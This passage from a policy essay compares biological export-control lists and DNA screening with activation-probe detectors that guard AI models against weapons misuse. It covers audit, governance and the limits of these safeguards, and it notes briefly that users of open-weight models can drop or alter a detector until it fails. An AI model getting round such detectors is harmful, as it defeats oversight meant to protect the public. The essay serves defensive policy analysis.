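The Russian objection delayed the amendment, but the final text had the consent of governments that distrusted one another. A company that changes its rules in a few weeks, by contrast, may restrict scientists in many countries without asking any of them. The treaty made up for a list that was slow to change by pairing it with a broad definition that already covered new weapons. A developer could similarly take stable categories from a list and use a broader rule about weapons for everything else, although a detector would apply the broader rule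 less predictably than a court would.

### One virus in 28 months

The Australia Group can change its lists without a treaty amendment, but its list of human and animal pathogens has also changed slowly. The table compares the versions of 21 November 2023 and 27 March 2026.

| | November 2023 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses | 58 | 57 |
| Bacteria | 22 | 22 |
| Toxins | 22 | 22 |
| Fungi | 2 | 2 |
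| Name of the botulinum entry | Botulinum toxins | Botulinum neurotoxins |
| Agents covered, by origin | Natural, enhanced or modified | Natural, enhanced, modified or made from scratch |

In 28 months, Australia Group members removed lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus and added no organism. The most important change may be the new wording about agents made from scratch, which makes clear that a pathogen or toxin is controlled even if it comes from a DNA synthesiser instead of a natural source. During that period, in June 2024, members also revised their common lists "in response to emerging threats" and updated the criteria for adding or removing items, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists, Talks Enforcement*. They also discussed DNA synthesis and artificial intelligence.

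A developer could easily follow a list this stable. Someone who had built a detector from the 2023 version would have had to delete one virus and check whether two wording changes affected the detector. Renaming the botulinum entry would affect only a detector that matches the exact phrase.

The stability is less reassuring as a guide to risk. Pathogens change little in two years, so a nearly constant list of them may be sensible. But what AI models can help people do with those pathogens changed a great deal over the same period, and a list of organisms can't show that change.

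### DNA screening moves towards function

Companies that sell DNA have had to apply lists to information for longer than chatbot developers have. The US government issued voluntary guidance for them in 2010. Edward You, who worked on that guidance for the FBI, recalls two questions in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026): what were people ordering, and with what intent? The experts involved knew far more about the first, so they developed lists and screening for sequences and did much less about human behaviour. He would now invite people who understand logistics and the relationships between customers and vendors.

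A list of dangerous organisms is a poor basis for screening DNA orders. Dangerous microbes have many ordinary genes that just keep them alive, so an order that matches a listed organism may be harmless. The list would also miss harmful sequences from organisms that are usually harmless. *Synthetic DNA and biosecurity* discusses both problems, along with genes that are dangerous only in combination. It recommends gradually adding information about what sequences do, without waiting until biologists fully understand how microbes cause disease.

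In October 2023, the US Department of Health and Human Services widened its definition of a "sequence of concern" to include sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity even when they do not come from a regulated agent, according to *Annotation of Functions of Sequences of Concern*. American guidance had taken 13 years to move beyond an approach based only on names of organisms. By then, *Function-based classification of hazardous biological sequences* (Gemler, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) had demonstrated a method that classifies individual sequences by function and combines the results to judge a whole genome.

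Governments have also moved, at different speeds, towards making screening compulsory. The 2024 American framework, which set the sequence lengths that Wittmann and colleagues tested, applied through conditions on federal research funding. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included screening and customer verification requirements for DNA providers, according to The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025). Britain's guidance of October 2024 was voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require screening in the EU.

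The move towards function supports the approach in Anthropic's chemical rulebook, which combines listed substances with activities. It also shows that the labels require a lot of work. *Annotation of Functions of Sequences of Concern* points out that researchers have sometimes used "virulence factor" for any gene that a microbe needs to survive in its host. A detector trained on that label would flag a lot of routine metabolism.

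Even labels that name only the organism can be wrong. Beal, Clore and Manthey (2023), in *Studying pathogens degrades BLAST-based pathogen identification*, examined a standard method that compares an ordered sequence with public databases and takes the best match. These databases rarely name the wrong organism, but some of the mistakes affect sequences that biotechnologists use all the time, so they can cause many false alarms. A company can trace a false alarm to the database entry that caused it and correct the entry. The same mistake in a probe's training data would be harder to find, because it would have slightly changed thousands of weights.

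### What the rules cost researchers

The clearest evidence that control lists burden research comes from delays and paperwork. The European Society for Virology argued in ESV (2015) that the licence requirement held up Fouchier's paper, which appeared on 22 June 2012, while the rival paper came out on 2 May. The licence can explain only part of the seven-week gap, because Fouchier had it before the rival paper appeared and the American board had asked him for further clarifications.

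The burden on a whole field could be larger. The society estimated that Dutch scientists publish about 100 manuscripts a year with information about listed pathogens, and Charatsis thinks that requiring approval for all of them would be cumbersome for both officials and scientists. The court upheld the requirement but accepted that it could harm research by delaying publication or restricting access to findings. Fouchier stopped discussing the disputed details in public while the matter was unresolved, although he had already announced the main result in Malta.

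Rules attached to funding can also disrupt research. In October 2014, the US government paused new grants for gain-of-function research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The following year, a Dutch member of parliament asked about a news report that the policy had halted some of the country's flu research. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the health minister said that Dutch-funded research would continue and that American-funded projects could continue if they met the new safety conditions. The minister did not say how many projects had stopped.

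American rules require everyone with access to select agents to have an FBI background check. Laboratories must control entry and keep inventories, and violations can bring up to ten years in prison. The National Research Council warned that excessive burdens could make the country less safe in the long run by discouraging research on treatments and prevention, but it did not estimate how much research had been lost.

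These burdens would take a different form in a chatbot. A licence application can take months to prepare but affects only a small number of scientists who know their work is sensitive, whereas a detector's false alarm may last only a moment but can affect anyone. In the invented example of 10 million exchanges, a detector flagged 5,000. A licensing office reviewing these one at a time, and spending three days on each as the Dutch government did on Fouchier's application, would need about 41 years. A developer can give only a tiny share of its flags the careful, individual judgement that makes licensing tolerable.

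Scientists who apply for a licence also receive a decision from a named office, and Fouchier's hospital was able to challenge that decision in court. The case ended inconclusively, but the government had to explain its reasoning in public. When an AI system sends a scientist's question about a listed toxin to a weaker model, the scientist usually gets only a notice.

### One list, many detectors

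A control list applies to every shipment, whoever makes the product, but a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. Models differ in their number of activations, so a probe's weights for one model may not even fit another. Two models with the same number would still use their activations differently, because each develops its own arrangement during training.

A developer can reuse much of the work for a new model. The rulebook, labelled conversations and test questions are ordinary text, so the developer can run them through the new model and train a new probe fairly cheaply. Checking the result takes longer. The long campaign of paid attacks on Cunningham and colleagues' final system tested only one combination of model and detectors. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months in 2026. A probe may still work well after a small update, but the company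 must test it again to know.

Models with public weights are a more fundamental problem, for both chatbots and protein design. A user can leave the detector out or change the model until the detector fails, and better probes would not prevent this. The Strategist describes open-weight models as more vulnerable to people who want to get around safeguards.

Export law has a similar limit, since it generally exempts information that is already public. Once a paper or a model is available to everyone, a government can do little to control who has it. For open-weight models, the Dutch case is therefore most relevant to the decision to release the weights. Like the decision about Fouchier's manuscript, it is hard to reverse and affects people worldwide at once. A detector can inform the release decision by showing what a model has learned, as the probes on Evo 2 did, but it can't enforce any conditions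 once the weights are released.

A detector is also harder for outsiders to understand than a list, which anyone can read. The pharmacy student would learn little from a probe's threshold without the weights, the activations and some way to interpret them. Publishing all of these could also help an attacker. The National Research Council saw a milder version of this conflict in its proposal for a database of dangerous sequences, since readers could learn from any useful database which sequences are dangerous. It thought the added risk was modest because the database would draw on published knowledge. But publishing a detector's exact boundary would reveal new information about where a safeguard fails.

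### Who should maintain and check detectors?

Developers are best placed to maintain detectors, because only they have constant access to the models and can respond quickly when a detector fails. But they also decide how many scientists to inconvenience and how much risk to accept, and both decisions affect their revenue. An opinion piece in The Strategist describes relying solely on private actors as "foolhardy" and calls for mandatory safeguards, clear legal liability and a system for monitoring and reporting incidents. It is about AI safety in general and does not discuss detectors on activations.

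Governments could do the checking instead, but independence would still be an issue. After the H5N1 dispute, the Dutch academy of sciences proposed a small permanent board to advise researchers on the risks of their work. The government declined in October 2014, saying its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. In his interview with Arms Control Law, Van der Bruggen objected that dual-use research raises more than export questions and that both offices belong to the government. The Pathogen Data Board that Bloomfield and colleagues want is a more recent version of this idea.

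International bodies have the advantage of covering many countries. The Strategist's commentary recommends that the Australia Group give more priority to AI, which its members have already discussed. The group is good at agreeing on names and specifications, but because it meets once a year, it could hardly supervise a detector that a company might retrain every few weeks.

Specialists from several governments could maintain the categories, which change slowly, while each developer builds and updates its own detector. An outside body could then test every new version on questions the developer has not seen, including near misses of the kind the National Research Council wanted for genetic sequences. Its auditors would need to report only the misses and false alarms in each field, and could do so without publishing or even knowing the detector's threshold. The hardest part would be finding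 enough experts to write and grade the questions, and keeping the questions secret.

Existing law gives some support for such checks but does not require a particular kind of detector. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges every state to "take and enforce effective measures" against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Dutch district court relied on the resolution when it read the research exemptions narrowly, so a government could plausibly cite it to justify rules for AI companies. But the resolution binds states, and each state decides what its companies must do.

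European law applies to developers more directly. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the accompanying code of practice includes chemical and biological attacks among them. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the act. To reduce the risk of such attacks, a company could use probes, text classifiers or restrictions on who may use the model. A regulator would probably care more about evidence that the safeguards work on the current version of the model than about which ones the company chose.
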